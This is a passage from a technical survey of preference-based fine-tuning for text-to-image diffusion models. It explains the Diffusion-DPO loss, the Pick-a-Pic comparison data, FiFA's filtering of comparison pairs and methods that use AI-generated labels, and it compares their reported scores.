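This may not matter much to a user who keeps the noise along with the model. It matters to someone who wants to combine the LoRA correction with another model or generate thousands of varied images from fresh noise. It also matters for estimating how much 512 labels can teach, since a list of good starting points is much less to learn than a change in how the model draws.

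### Variety, appearance and alignment

In an appendix, Hiranaka and colleagues also measured the diversity of the images, calculated as one minus the average CLIP similarity between every two images in a batch. On this measure, HERO's images were slightly less varied than the original model's and about as varied as those from the rewritten prompts. They were more varied than DreamBooth's on three of the five tasks, but not on the cat or the mountains.

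The measure would decline somewhat from success alone, because the batch contains fewer failed images. It also relies on CLIP, which detects a missing vase but may be much less sensitive to every vase having the same shape or every rose sitting in the same corner. Reusing noise could produce that kind of sameness.

The share of each batch that starts from the best noise, β, controls the risk that a single favourite will lead training towards an inferior kind of picture. With β at 1, all the images start from similar noises, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between any two. On the cat prompt, this version finished with a success rate of 70.8%, compared with 75% for a β of 0.5, and its results varied widely between runs in the early rounds. With β at 0, the batch starts from all the good noises equally. The final success rate was about the same as with β at 1, but the risk of getting stuck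 is lower. Hiranaka and colleagues say that a high β can speed up training but reduce diversity, though their comparison of settings shows only success rates.

HERO used ImageReward to measure appearance. It scored higher than the alternatives on three of the five tasks, and its score held roughly steady during training, although the labellers weren't asked to consider beauty. ImageReward wasn't the training target, but its score also rises with correctness, so it could hide a small loss of visual quality. HERO's evaluation didn't include a human vote on fidelity or FID, the two measures that showed a drop in image quality after the training by Lee and colleagues.

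The pictures generally matched the prompt better after further rounds, as measured by the CLIP score and by BLIP, a network that estimates how likely a caption is to match a picture. This agrees with the human judgments.

### Later methods for very small label budgets

Some later researchers have reduced the labelling by learning only the user's taste and leaving the image model unchanged. *Personalize at Test Time* (Hu, 2026) reports the clearest measured success. A shared network scores every image on 50 visual dimensions, condensed from hundreds of attributes. For each user, the method then fits 50 weights to that person's past choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, and the weighted score guides generation. The method predicted about 77% of the choices it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing.

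Fitting 50 weights takes far less information than training a reward model, and the frozen image model can't lose any of its abilities. But the approach works only for tastes that the 50 dimensions can express, and somebody has to build the shared network first. *Premier* (2026) also reduces how much has to be estimated for each new user. It describes each user by a list of numbers and represents a new user as a mixture of earlier ones, so the new user's few choices only have to determine the proportions of the mixture. A person whose taste resembles nobody else's would presumably gain less.

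*Instant Preference Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) also avoids fine-tuning. A language model that can read images infers what the user likes from a single favourite picture, and the user corrects the results as they appear.

Researchers who do train the image model have kept HERO's pattern of generating, selecting and training again. *Break Stylistic Sophon* (2025) describes a way to teach a model an artistic style from one reference picture. After a first round of training, a person selects the 50 generated images that best match the style, and the final LoRA trains on a set of 100. The paper reports less overfitting and more varied results than training on the single picture. In *PrefPaint* (2025), medical experts rate images from a model that fills in missing regions of medical pictures, and each round of ratings produces a new LoRA version. The system stores the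 versions as a tree, so a user can return to an earlier one if training goes wrong.

Automatic labels could also replace most of the human ones. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) uses a language model to write a matching and a mismatched caption for each image, much as Lee and colleagues generated false prompts. This costs almost nothing, but the image model can learn only what a caption can state, so it wouldn't learn that one person likes snow.

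In *SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026), an image model learns from human preferences and then labels its own pictures. The "minimal" human feedback is 50,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs, about a hundred times HERO's budget for one prompt, though it covers all kinds of prompts. After training on these pairs, the model makes eight images for each new prompt and scores them by how much better it predicts the noise added to them than the reference model does. The best and worst images become a new preference pair, and the training mixes in human pairs to limit drift.

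On Stable Diffusion v1.5, the average ImageReward score rose from −0.01 to 0.07 after training on the human pairs, and to 0.23 after three rounds of self-labelling. Most of this gain came after the human labelling had ended, which suggests that a model can learn considerably more from a set of preferences than it does in one round of training. Diffusion-DPO, trained on the full 851,000 pairs, scored 0.21 on ImageReward but was slightly ahead on PickScore, at 21.07 to 21.00.

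## Diffusion-DPO: training on 851,000 comparisons from Pick-a-Pic

HERO adapted a model to one prompt with one person's labels. In 2024, Bram Wallace, Meihua Dang and colleagues presented Diffusion-DPO, which trains on 851,293 choices that thousands of people made between images for almost 59,000 prompts. Other research groups have repeatedly tested its public versions of Stable Diffusion v1.5 and SDXL because they have become standard baselines.

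### Who made the choices

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected the *Pick-a-Pic* choices through a web application. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one and the user chose again, until they changed the prompt. The 6,394 users made 968,965 choices, about 150 each, on 66,798 prompts. The researchers found these users through social media and didn't pay them, so most presumably wanted the pictures. The application required a login, and the researchers banned people who judged implausibly fast or generated explicit images.

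Researchers usually drop the ties, about 12% of the choices, before training. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the second version of the dataset, this leaves 851,293 preference pairs from 58,960 prompts, or about 14 per prompt. These pairs overlap because the preferred image stays on the screen for the next comparison, so an image chosen five times in a row is the winner in five pairs.

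The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, early variants of SDXL, and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The application also varied the guidance scale. Some choices therefore reflect general differences between models or settings. For example, users usually preferred Dreamlike's images to Stable Diffusion 2.1's, and images made with a guidance scale of 9 to those made with 3.

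Users' choices are hard to predict. Kirstain and colleagues had their own friends and co-workers judge the same pairs, and these outsiders agreed with the users 68.0% of the time, with half credit when only one side declared a tie. Random guessing scored 56.8%, so the outsiders got only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. PickScore, the reward model trained on the dataset, scored 70.5%. Users knew what picture they had in mind and the outsiders saw only the prompt, so carelessness isn't the only reason they disagreed.

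Users also differ in their tastes. The dataset includes an anonymous ID for each user, which Hu used to learn separate preferences for the 631 people with the most choices. Diffusion-DPO ignores these IDs and treats all the choices as if every user had the same tastes.

### The loss, term by term

Like D3PO, Diffusion-DPO replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with a comparison of the trained and reference models' probabilities. Since the exact probability of a finished image is too hard to calculate, the method uses denoising errors instead, as reward-weighted training does.

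For each preference pair, the program picks a random noise level and adds noise to both images. The trained model and the reference model then predict the noise in each one. The error is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the noise that the program added. The gain on an image x is

gain(x) = reference model's error on x − trained model's error on x

A positive gain means that the trained model predicts the noise in this image better than the reference model does. The loss is

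loss = −log σ(B × [gain(winner) − gain(loser)])

where σ is the same function as in D3PO's loss. The weight B combines β, the price of drifting from the reference model, with the number of denoising steps and a factor for the noise level. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) use a weight of 5,000 in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*.

As in D3PO, the loss starts at 0.693. If training lowers the error on the winner by 0.0001 and raises the error on the loser by the same amount, the gains differ by 0.0002. Multiplying by 5,000 gives 1. Since σ(1) is 0.731, the loss falls to 0.313, and the push on this pair is about half as strong as at the start.

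With a weight of 1,000, the same change would reduce the loss only to 0.598, and the push would remain almost as strong as it was before the change. As with β in D3PO, a higher weight keeps the model closer to the reference model.

Diffusion-DPO approximates the exact loss in two ways. It applies the logarithm at each noise level separately and then averages, whereas the exact loss averages first. This gives an upper limit on the exact loss. It also makes the noisy images by adding noise to finished ones, instead of taking half-finished images from the model's own denoising paths.

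### A lower loss with a worse winner

The loss depends only on the difference between the two gains, so it can fall even when the model gets worse at both images, including the one people preferred. Suppose training raises the error on the winner by 0.0001 and on the loser by 0.0003. The gains are −0.0001 and −0.0003, so the difference is again 0.0002 and the loss again falls to 0.313.

*Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) reports that this problem occurs in practice. Penalising the losing image too strongly can also make the model worse at the winning one. The two images share a prompt and often much of their content, so a change that damages one may easily damage the other. The paper adjusts each update so that, to a first approximation, the error on the winner doesn't rise.

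Other researchers have limited the loser's influence directly. *PrefPI* (2026) caps the loser's term when applying the loss to a model that generates trajectories instead of pictures, and reports that this and related changes made training much more stable. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* uses a similar cap because image quality deteriorated after several training steps without it.

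Kang and colleagues tested whether the trained model had learned to tell winners from losers. They took 5,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic's validation set and counted how often the gain was higher on the winner. For the public Diffusion-DPO version of v1.5, it was higher in 48.3% of pairs, no better than guessing. But the same model's images beat those of the original v1.5 in 67% of comparisons, averaged over five automatic scores. Training had evidently improved the images without teaching the model to rank new pairs, even though the loss is designed to teach that ranking. With their modified training, the gain was higher on the winner in 60% of pairs, so the test can detect some learning.

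### Stored images instead of the model's own

Diffusion-DPO needs only finished pictures, which can come from any model, so choices between images from SDXL variants can train v1.5, and many research groups can reuse the same labels. D3PO also needs a record of each image's denoising steps, and it needs new labels in every round.

Using existing comparisons also makes training simpler, because the model doesn't have to generate any images. But labels collected beforehand can't correct faults that appear during training. Kang and colleagues trained v1.5 for 1,000 updates of 2,048 pairs, enough to use each pair a little more than twice. For SDXL, 600 updates used each pair about one and a half times.

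D3PO also replaces the reference model after every round, while Diffusion-DPO keeps the original throughout. Kang and colleagues tried replacing it every 32 updates in Diffusion-DPO, and the trained model lost its ability to make plausible images. When they instead stopped replacing it after it had moved a set distance from the original, the average win rate of v1.5 over its untrained version rose from 69% to 77%. A fixed reference helps the model keep making plausible images, but apparently also limits how much it learns from the labels.

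### Gains on SDXL

Li and colleagues tested the public Diffusion-DPO version of SDXL on three sets of prompts. The Pick-a-Pic test prompts come from the same application as the training data, but the dataset's creators kept them out of the training set. The other two sets, HPSv2 and PartiPrompts, come from elsewhere. *FestDPO* (2026) describes the HPSv2 benchmark as 3,200 prompts divided equally among animation, concept art, paintings and photographs, and PartiPrompts as 1,632 prompts chosen to test a wide range of abilities.

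| Prompts | PickScore, before and after | ImageReward, before and after | Aesthetic score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 0.2203 → 0.2256 | 0.511 → 0.758 | 5.99 → 5.99 |
| HPSv2 | 0.2271 → 0.2314 | 0.675 → 0.961 | 6.11 → 6.15 |
| PartiPrompts | 0.2249 → 0.2286 | 0.601 → 0.952 | 5.76 → 5.79 |

Many papers multiply PickScore by 100, which makes the first row a rise from 22.03 to 22.56. The Bradley–Terry formula applies directly on that scale, and a difference of 0.53 corresponds to a 63% chance that a user would pick the new image. ImageReward is a more independent test than PickScore for a model trained on Pick-a-Pic. It rose at least as much on the two outside prompt sets as on Pick-a-Pic's own prompts, so the improvement was not limited to the kinds of prompt that Pick-a-Pic users write.

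The aesthetic score barely changed. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared images from the trained and original SDXL on Pick-a-Pic prompts. The trained model won 73% of comparisons on PickScore and 68% on ImageReward, but only 51% on the aesthetic score. It also won 61% on the CLIP score, so at least part of the gain seems to come from matching the prompt better.

The scores vary between research groups, which use different sampling settings, but the gains are more consistent. On v1.5, three groups measured a rise in ImageReward of about 0.2: from −0.15 to 0.08 (Li and colleagues), from 0.07 to 0.25 (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *ToPO*), and from 0.16 to 0.33 (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *When Preference Labels Fall Short*).

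An experiment with human raters gives indirect reason for more caution. Xu and colleagues trained SDXL with a modified form of Diffusion-DPO, and 16 participants compared its images with those from the original SDXL and from SDXL trained with standard Diffusion-DPO. They preferred the modified version to the original in 66.0% of comparisons and to the standard Diffusion-DPO version in 63.3%. These similar results suggest that standard Diffusion-DPO had not made SDXL look much better to them, since a large improvement should have clearly reduced the modified version's lead.

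### Small gains on colour and count

Xu and colleagues also ran the public Diffusion-DPO models on GenEval. The table shows the share of correct images:

| Task | v1.5, before and after | SDXL, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of one object | 75.5% → 79.3% | 87.2% → 86.4% |
| Two objects in two colours | 6.0% → 9.0% | 26.5% → 29.8% |
| Count | 37.2% → 39.4% | 41.9% → 45.0% |

Most of these changes are too small to distinguish from chance. GenEval's counting task uses 320 images, so SDXL's three-point gain amounts to ten more correct images. The clearest improvement was on another benchmark, T2I-CompBench, where SDXL's colour score rose from 0.63 to 0.72, while its counting score rose only from 0.51 to 0.54.

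Labels that target counting appear to improve it much more than Pick-a-Pic's comparisons do. Zhang and Liu's short training run gained ten points on counting from 14,000 automatic verdicts, while Diffusion-DPO gained two or three points from about 60 times as many labels. The comparison is rough because the models and labels differ.

One reason may be that Pick-a-Pic doesn't record why a user chose an image. Xu and colleagues give the example of a robot with the number 42 on its chest. A user may choose one image because the number is legible, but the two images will also differ in background, pose and lighting. Diffusion-DPO spreads credit for the choice evenly over the whole picture and all the noise levels, so most of the update comes from differences that had nothing to do with the choice.

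Their method, ToPO, tries to direct the credit without more human labels. It finds the regions and noise levels where the reference model's errors differ most between the two images, then gives more weight to regions that the model associates with words in the prompt. With this weighting, SDXL drew the right number of objects in 49.2% of images and the right colour for a single object in 90.7%.

It's unclear how the weighting helps with counting. In a separate check, Xu and colleagues measured how much weight the method gave to the word that mattered most in a prompt. Words for colour, shape and texture received 26% to 40% more weight than other words. Number words received no extra weight, perhaps because a number describes a group of objects and has no region of its own.

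### Are the labels the bottleneck?

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 attribute the limits of this kind of training to the labels. *Free Lunch Alignment* argues that the labels are noisy and inconsistent because a single choice mixes image quality, prompt alignment and personal taste. It also argues that labels can lose their value when a newer image model replaces the old one, so researchers may have to collect them again.

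Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* that a pair may teach little if both images are good, and gives the model no good example to learn from if both are bad. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) provides some evidence on the first point. It used a reward model to measure the difference between the images in each pair, and found that DPO learned faster and reached a better result on pairs with a large difference than on near-ties. The DPO loss does not take the size of this difference into account, so it treats a narrow preference the same as an obvious one.

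Chen and colleagues show preferred images from Pick-a-Pic with malformed details or unnatural colours, and argue that a model can't learn what a really good picture looks like from such examples. Their measurements on two models support this. On DeQA, a network that rates the technical quality of an image, v1.5 scored 3.70 before Diffusion-DPO and 3.78 afterwards. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium fell from 4.09 to 3.96, although its preference scores rose. One would expect this if the images in the dataset were better than those of v1.5 but worse than those of 3.5 Medium.

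Ordinary training on the preferred images alone gives similar evidence, because it helped v1.5 much more than SDXL. Li and colleagues found that it raised v1.5's ImageReward score from −0.15 to 0.50, while Diffusion-DPO reached 0.08. It raised SDXL's score only from 0.51 to 0.58, while Diffusion-DPO reached 0.76. In tests by Xu and colleagues, it made SDXL worse. Many of the preferred images came from models stronger than v1.5, so v1.5 could improve by copying them, but SDXL had little to gain. Comparisons can still help a model that gains little from copying, as they did in the D3PO experiment, where copying the preferred images brought no visible benefit.

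But the labels can't be the only limit, because models trained with other methods have learned more from the same pairs. Li and colleagues show that Diffusion-DPO approximately minimises a form of KL divergence that penalises the model for missing any kind of picture people like, which pushes it to cover them all. Their own loss reverses the KL, so the model concentrates on the kinds people like most. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, this raised v1.5's ImageReward score to 0.54 and SDXL's to 0.86. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the two losses scored almost the same, with 1.22 for ordinary DPO and 1.25 for the new one. The better loss helped the older models a great deal and the newest one very little, which again fits the view that a stronger model has less to learn from these images.

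### Real photographs in place of preference pairs

Chen and colleagues tried to do without human comparisons. They took professional photographs from an existing dataset, used one program to find the most noticeable region of each, and used another, based on v1.5, to repaint it. The repainted version usually looked worse or matched the caption less well, so they treated the original as the winner and the repainted version as the loser. They kept the 512 pairs whose original photographs had the highest PickScore.

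The first of two training stages made the photographs more likely and the model's own images less likely. The second applied the Diffusion-DPO loss to the 512 pairs. The table compares the results with those from training on all of Pick-a-Pic. The v1.5 tests used Pick-a-Pic prompts, and the Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tests used DrawBench, another standard prompt set.

| Model and training | ImageReward | HPSv3 | DeQA (image quality) |
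|---|---|---|---|
| v1.5, original | 0.16 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| v1.5, Diffusion-DPO, 851,000 pairs | 0.33 | 6.80 | 3.78 |
| v1.5, 512 photograph pairs | 0.38 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| 3.5 Medium, original | 0.79 | 10.03 | 4.09 |
| 3.5 Medium, Diffusion-DPO, 851,000 pairs | 0.97 | 10.79 | 3.96 |
| 3.5 Medium, 512 photograph pairs | 1.08 | 12.77 | 4.26 |

HPSv3 is a newer preference score. Training on the 512 pairs matched or beat training on the full dataset on all three measures, and it improved image quality on the newer model, where Diffusion-DPO had reduced it. In a test with 18 participants and 60 prompts, people also preferred the resulting version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to the competing models.

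On v1.5, the second stage alone, which trains on the pairs, raised the HPSv3 score only from 5.98 to 6.11. The first stage alone raised it to 6.83, and both together raised it to 7.33. Going from 256 to 512 photographs improved most measures, but adding more helped little.

The pictures did not have to be photographs either. When Chen and colleagues started from Pick-a-Pic images, v1.5's ImageReward score reached 0.67, and with popular AI-generated pictures from the website Civitai it reached 0.74. The Civitai pictures also did slightly better than the photographs on image quality, while the Pick-a-Pic pictures left it almost unchanged. The selection of good images and the first stage of training therefore seem to matter more than whether the images are photographs.

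The method also relies on human judgement. People had chosen the photographs for their appearance, and PickScore, which was trained on human choices, selected the final 512. The method needs no new labels, but it uses old ones to pick its examples.

Wu and colleagues use old labels in much the same way. They scored all the images in the Pick-a-Pic training set with HPSv2 and kept the best 500. They then trained the model to imitate those images and move away from its own output, so the negative examples changed as the model did. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, their version of v1.5 beat the public Diffusion-DPO version in 84% of comparisons on ImageReward and 78% on PickScore. But it won only 41% on the CLIP score, so it may have gained in appeal and lost some prompt alignment.

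Much of this lead came from the choice of images. When Wu and colleagues trained v1.5 on the same 500 images in the ordinary way before applying Diffusion-DPO, their own method's win rate on ImageReward fell from 84% to 56%. Human raters preferred their method to this stronger Diffusion-DPO model 57% of the time.

### Altered captions

*Free Lunch Alignment* trains on false captions written by a language model, which might change three trees to five. A version of the Diffusion-DPO loss trains the image model to fit the picture better under the true caption than under the false one. In one experiment the pictures were the winners from Pick-a-Pic, without the losing images. The table shows how often each trained version of v1.5 beat the original on Pick-a-Pic prompts:

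| Training | PickScore | CLIP score | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winners only, ordinary training | 70.2% | 61.2% | 84.2% | 76.4% |
| Diffusion-DPO, winners and losers | 71.6% | 58.8% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| Winners with true and altered captions | 70.6% | 62.6% | 75.8% | 75.8% |

Altered captions did better than Diffusion-DPO on three of the four scores, but ordinary training on the winners did about as well or better on every score except CLIP. Here too, most of the gain seems to come from having good pictures to copy.

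A second experiment gives better evidence that altered captions help. It used a synthetic dataset of a million captioned images and no human preferences. After ordinary training on these images, v1.5 scored higher than the original version on ImageReward in 76% of comparisons on HPSv2 prompts. Further training with altered captions raised this win rate to 82% and the CLIP win rate from 52% to 56%.

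The language model had instructions to change the number of objects, among many other things, but to avoid simple changes of colour. The method therefore trains the image model directly on numbers and much less on colour words. The published win rates cover prompts of all kinds, so they don't show whether this training made the image model's counting more accurate.

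## 5,000 selected comparisons against the full Pick-a-Pic set

Diffusion-DPO gives a narrow preference the same weight as an obvious one. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested whether a small, well-chosen part of Pick-a-Pic could replace the whole. Their method, FiFA, scores every pair automatically and keeps the top 5,000 (0.6% of the dataset), covering about 2,000 prompts. Models trained on these pairs matched or beat models trained on all 850,000, both on automatic scores and in a human vote. However, FiFA chose the pairs using a reward model trained on hundreds of thousands of labels, so the result doesn't show that 5,000 labels are enough.

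### How FiFA scores a pair

The score of a pair is

gap + α × prompt quality + γ × log(distance)

The gap is the absolute difference between the two images' PickScores. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, rates the prompt's quality from 0 to 10. Its instructions are to mark down typos, repetition and prompts that are too easy or too hard, and to give sexual or otherwise explicit content a 0. The distance measures how far the prompt lies from its near neighbours in a numerical space of meanings, so an unusual request scores higher than a common one. Yang, Kim and colleagues set both α and γ to 0.5.

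Two invented pairs illustrate the calculation, with PickScore multiplied by 100 as usual. The first has the prompt "a cute halfling woman riding a friendly fuzzy spider while on an adventure", which the language model gave a 9. With a gap of 2 and a distance of 0.8, the pair scores 2 + 4.5 − 0.11 = 6.39. The second has the prompt "A man with a hat", which got a 3. With a gap of 3.5 and a distance of 0.2, it scores 3.5 + 1.5 − 0.80 = 4.20. The first pair ranks higher despite its smaller gap.

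The gap indicates how far to trust the label. By the Bradley–Terry formula, 95 in 100 users would prefer the same image if the gap were 3, but only 55 in 100 would if it were 0.2. A single label on a pair with a gap of 0.2 is little better than a coin toss, and most pairs in Pick-a-Pic have small gaps.

Choosing pairs by the gap alone favors prompts with lower quality scores (5.71 on average, compared with 6.81 for the full dataset) and less varied vocabulary. The other two terms are meant to correct this. FiFA also takes no more than five pairs from any one prompt, and doubles that limit only if it can't otherwise find enough pairs.

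Yang, Kim and colleagues add a theoretical argument for large gaps and varied prompts. If the reward were a weighted sum of image features, comparisons between images that differ greatly and in many ways would determine the weights with the fewest labels, just as two points far apart fix the slope of a line better than two close together.

### Scores and votes

The table compares the original models with models trained on the full dataset and models trained on the selected pairs. The hours are for one NVIDIA A6000 graphics card, and the FiFA hours include the time spent scoring pairs.

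| Model and training | PickScore, Pick-a-Pic prompts | PickScore, PartiPrompts | HPSv2, Pick-a-Pic prompts | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1.5, original | 20.82 | 21.43 | 26.26 | – |
| v1.5, full dataset | 21.19 | 21.68 | 26.37 | 56 |
| v1.5, 5,000 selected pairs | 21.64 | 22.06 | 26.95 | 14 |
| SDXL, original | 22.23 | 22.56 | 26.85 | – |
| SDXL, full dataset | 22.73 | 22.96 | 27.32 | 1,760 |
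| SDXL, 5,000 selected pairs | 22.76 | 22.97 | 27.42 | 18 |

On v1.5, the selected pairs raised PickScore by 0.82 on Pick-a-Pic's test prompts, more than twice the gain from the full dataset. The 0.45 difference between the two trained models corresponds to a 61% chance that a user would choose the FiFA model's image. The difference was almost as large on PartiPrompts, so labels on 2,000 prompts were enough to improve scores on prompts nobody had labelled.

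On SDXL, the model trained on 5,000 selected comparisons and the one trained on the full Pick-a-Pic set had nearly the same PickScore. Training took 18 hours of computing on the selected comparisons and 1,760 on the full set, though Yang, Kim and colleagues estimated the second figure from the speed of the first 20 updates.

Human raters saw a clearer difference between the two versions of SDXL. Three people compared the models' images for each of 400 prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark. Overall, they preferred the FiFA model's image in 54.8% of votes and the full-data model's in 37.0%, and the rest were ties. The FiFA model also led by 54.3% to 37.2% on visual appeal and by 46.3% to 31.2% on prompt alignment. The overall lead of 17.8 points would have a margin of error of about nine points even if the three raters for each prompt always agreed, which would leave only 400 independent votes.

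People preferred the FiFA model's images more often than PickScore predicts. On the same benchmark, the FiFA model's average score was 23.17 and the other model's was 23.10, which implies that people would choose the FiFA model's image 52% of the time. Leaving out ties, they chose it 60% of the time.

### Why neither 500 nor 50,000 pairs did as well

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Yang, Kim and colleagues trained v1.5 on subsets chosen in other ways and compared the PickScores. FiFA's subset gave a higher score than random pairs, pairs whose preferred image had a high score on its own, and pairs chosen by two standard techniques for shrinking a dataset. Pairs with small gaps gave the lowest score.

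Most of the improvement came from selecting pairs by their gap. Prompt quality and variety had no particular effect alone and raised the score slightly when combined with the gap. When the researchers removed the 10% of pairs with the largest gaps before running FiFA, the result was significantly worse. Selecting pairs only for high-scoring winners also did worse, probably because many of the losers were good too.

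They then varied the number of pairs from 500 to 50,000. The score rose until 5,000 pairs, then fell. With fewer pairs, the model sees too few prompts and images and overfits to them. The main run on v1.5 made 1,000 updates with 128 pairs each, enough to use each of 5,000 pairs about 26 times. With 500 pairs, the same number of updates would use each one 256 times.

FiFA adds pairs in order of score, so each pair added above the peak is worse than those already in the set. Going from 5,000 to 50,000 brings in pairs with smaller gaps, which make their labels less reliable, and poorer prompts. Because quality falls as quantity rises, the decline isn't evidence that additional labels are harmful in themselves. Yang, Kim and colleagues say that more data should help if the original dataset is good. The best number of pairs therefore probably depends on the dataset.

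### PickScore as both selector and judge

The experiment used PickScore both to select the training pairs and to evaluate the trained model. If PickScore overrates strong colours, for example, many of the pairs with the largest score gaps will contain one colourful image and one dull one. A model trained on them may learn to use stronger colours, which will raise its PickScore even if people don't think the images are better.

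Wu and colleagues guarded against this problem when they trained v1.5 on 500 images selected with HPSv2. They left HPSv2 out of their win rates and also asked people to compare images from the trained and original models. People preferred the trained model's images 75% of the time.

FiFA's lead on v1.5 holds up when HPSv2 is the judge, at 26.95 to 26.37, and the aesthetic score also favours it, at 5.52 to 5.42. But a second experiment gives more reason for doubt. Yang, Kim and colleagues used HPSv2 to choose 5,000 pairs from its own training data, which contains 645,000. These are the results on Pick-a-Pic prompts:

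| Model and score | Original | All 645,000 pairs | 5,000 selected by HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1.5, HPSv2 | 26.11 | 26.46 | 27.03 |
| v1.5, PickScore | 20.82 | 20.91 | 20.90 |
| SDXL, HPSv2 | 26.85 | 26.98 | 27.26 |
| SDXL, PickScore | 22.28 | 22.32 | 22.24 |

Training on the selected pairs gives much higher HPSv2 scores than training on the full set, but it gives no advantage on PickScore, where SDXL ends slightly below where it started. SDXL's aesthetic score rose from 5.83 to 5.93, so its images may have become more attractive, but much of the gain in preference appeared only on HPSv2, the score used to select the pairs.

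### A different training recipe

The small and large runs also used different training settings. On v1.5, FiFA's learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, started at ten times the full-data run's full rate, and each update used 128 pairs instead of 2,048. FiFA's rate fell to a quarter of its starting value after 200 updates and a tenth after 400, while the full-data run took 500 updates to build up to its full rate. Over 1,000 updates, FiFA's learning rates add up to about four times the full-data run's total.

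The small run could therefore move the model much further from its starting point. This may explain some of its lead on v1.5, and training on the full dataset might also have worked better at a higher learning rate.

The comparison with random pairs is better evidence that selection helps, because Yang, Kim and colleagues describe the same settings for all their training on smaller sets. It still relies on PickScore to evaluate the results.

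The human vote avoids that problem and is the strongest result in favour of FiFA. However, it compared FiFA's version of SDXL with the public Diffusion-DPO version, which another team had trained with its own settings. The vote shows that 5,000 pairs can produce a model people prefer to a well-known one trained on 850,000 pairs, but it can't separate the effect of choosing the pairs from the effect of how the model was trained on them.

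### Labels used and labels collected

FiFA trains the image model on only 5,000 labelled pairs, one in 170 of the full set, but selecting them depends on far more labels. PickScore learned from 584,000 preference pairs, which lets it identify pairs on which most users would agree. A researcher without a reward model who collected 5,000 comparisons in the same application would have something close to the random subset, which did worse.

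A researcher who already has a reward model could use it to reduce future labelling. The gap between two images' scores doesn't depend on which one a person chose, so a program could generate many pairs and send people only those with the widest gaps. But human answers add the least information on those pairs. If the reward model correctly predicts that 95 people in 100 would choose the same image, an answer carries about 0.29 bits on average, compared with 0.99 bits when the split is 55 to 45. Training on wide gaps therefore largely passes on to the image model what the reward model has already learned.

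FiFA can also select pairs with a reward model other than PickScore. When Yang, Kim and colleagues used ImageReward to choose the pairs, the text-to-image model's ImageReward score rose faster than with random pairs or the full dataset. ImageReward was trained on a large set of human labels from outside Pick-a-Pic. As with PickScore, the same reward model both chose the pairs and scored the results.

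### A quarter of the labels on the selected pairs

Once someone has selected the pairs, most of the human labels on them may be replaceable. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, kept 1,250 of the human labels on FiFA's 5,000 pairs and had Qwen2.5-VL, an AI model that can read images, label the other 3,750. They measured PickScore on PartiPrompts:

| Labels and training | v1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
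| 1,250 human labels | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI labels, ordinary DPO | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI labels, DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human labels | 21.88 | 22.84 |

DeDPO first calculates the DPO loss on all the pairs using the AI's labels. For each pair that people also labelled, it then adds a correction equal to the change in loss when the human label replaces the AI's. People labelled a random quarter of the pairs, so each correction counts four times, once for the pair itself and three times for unchecked pairs on which the AI may have made the same kind of mistake.

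With that correction, 1,250 human labels did as well as 5,000. In a separate check, Qwen's labels matched people's on just over 80% of the pairs. Outsiders agreed with the users on only 68% of ordinary Pick-a-Pic comparisons, so the selected pairs are probably easier to judge. CLIP's labels matched people's only about half the time, but DeDPO still reached 21.90 on v1.5 with those labels, compared with 21.46 for ordinary DPO.

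Pham and colleagues did not take labels from reward models trained on large preference datasets, because they wanted to test a setting with few human judgements. But the pairs had been selected using PickScore, which is such a model, so the experiment doesn't show what 1,250 labels would achieve for someone without one.

They also enlarged the training set from 5,000 to 100,000 pairs, keeping a quarter of the labels human. This raised the number of human labels from 1,250 to 25,000, but v1.5's PickScore barely changed. With ordinary DPO it rose from 21.71 to 21.79 at 20,000 pairs, then fell to 21.70 at 100,000. With DeDPO it went from 21.91 to 21.87. These differences are too small for users to notice. They are consistent with additional Pick-a-Pic pairs contributing little under this kind of training, but they don't show a sharp decline.

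The difference between the models was larger when Gemini 2.5 Flash judged their images than when PickScore scored them. In a test of SDXL models on 200 prompts, Gemini chose DeDPO's image about 57% of the time and the image from the model trained on 5,000 human labels about 30% of the time, for both general preference and visual appeal. No people took part in that test, so the result may reflect Gemini's own biases.

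### Harmful images from neutral prompts

Some of the prompts in Pick-a-Pic are sexual or violent. Yang, Kim and colleagues tested their effect with three prompts that didn't ask for such content: "a woman standing", "a beautiful woman" and "a hot girl". They generated 200 images per prompt from each model. Three of the authors then decided by majority vote which images contained nudity, vulgarity or other harmful elements.

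Training on the full dataset increased the share of harmful images by at least 30% on every prompt. The model trained on FiFA's pairs produced less than half as many harmful images as the full-data model, and fewer than the original model. The choice of prompts probably explains this, because a smaller change to the weights could account for fewer harmful images than the full-data model but not for fewer than the original. The language model gives explicit prompts a score of 0, which lowers a pair's total by several points and usually keeps it out of the top 5,000.

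The test covers only three prompts on one subject, and the authors who marked the images had an interest in the outcome. Still, it shows a problem that preference scores don't measure. People who want sexual images will prefer the more explicit of two, and a model trained on their choices with Diffusion-DPO can produce more explicit images for users who asked for something else. Selecting by the gap alone could make this worse, because it favours poorer prompts.

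### Other ways to choose pairs

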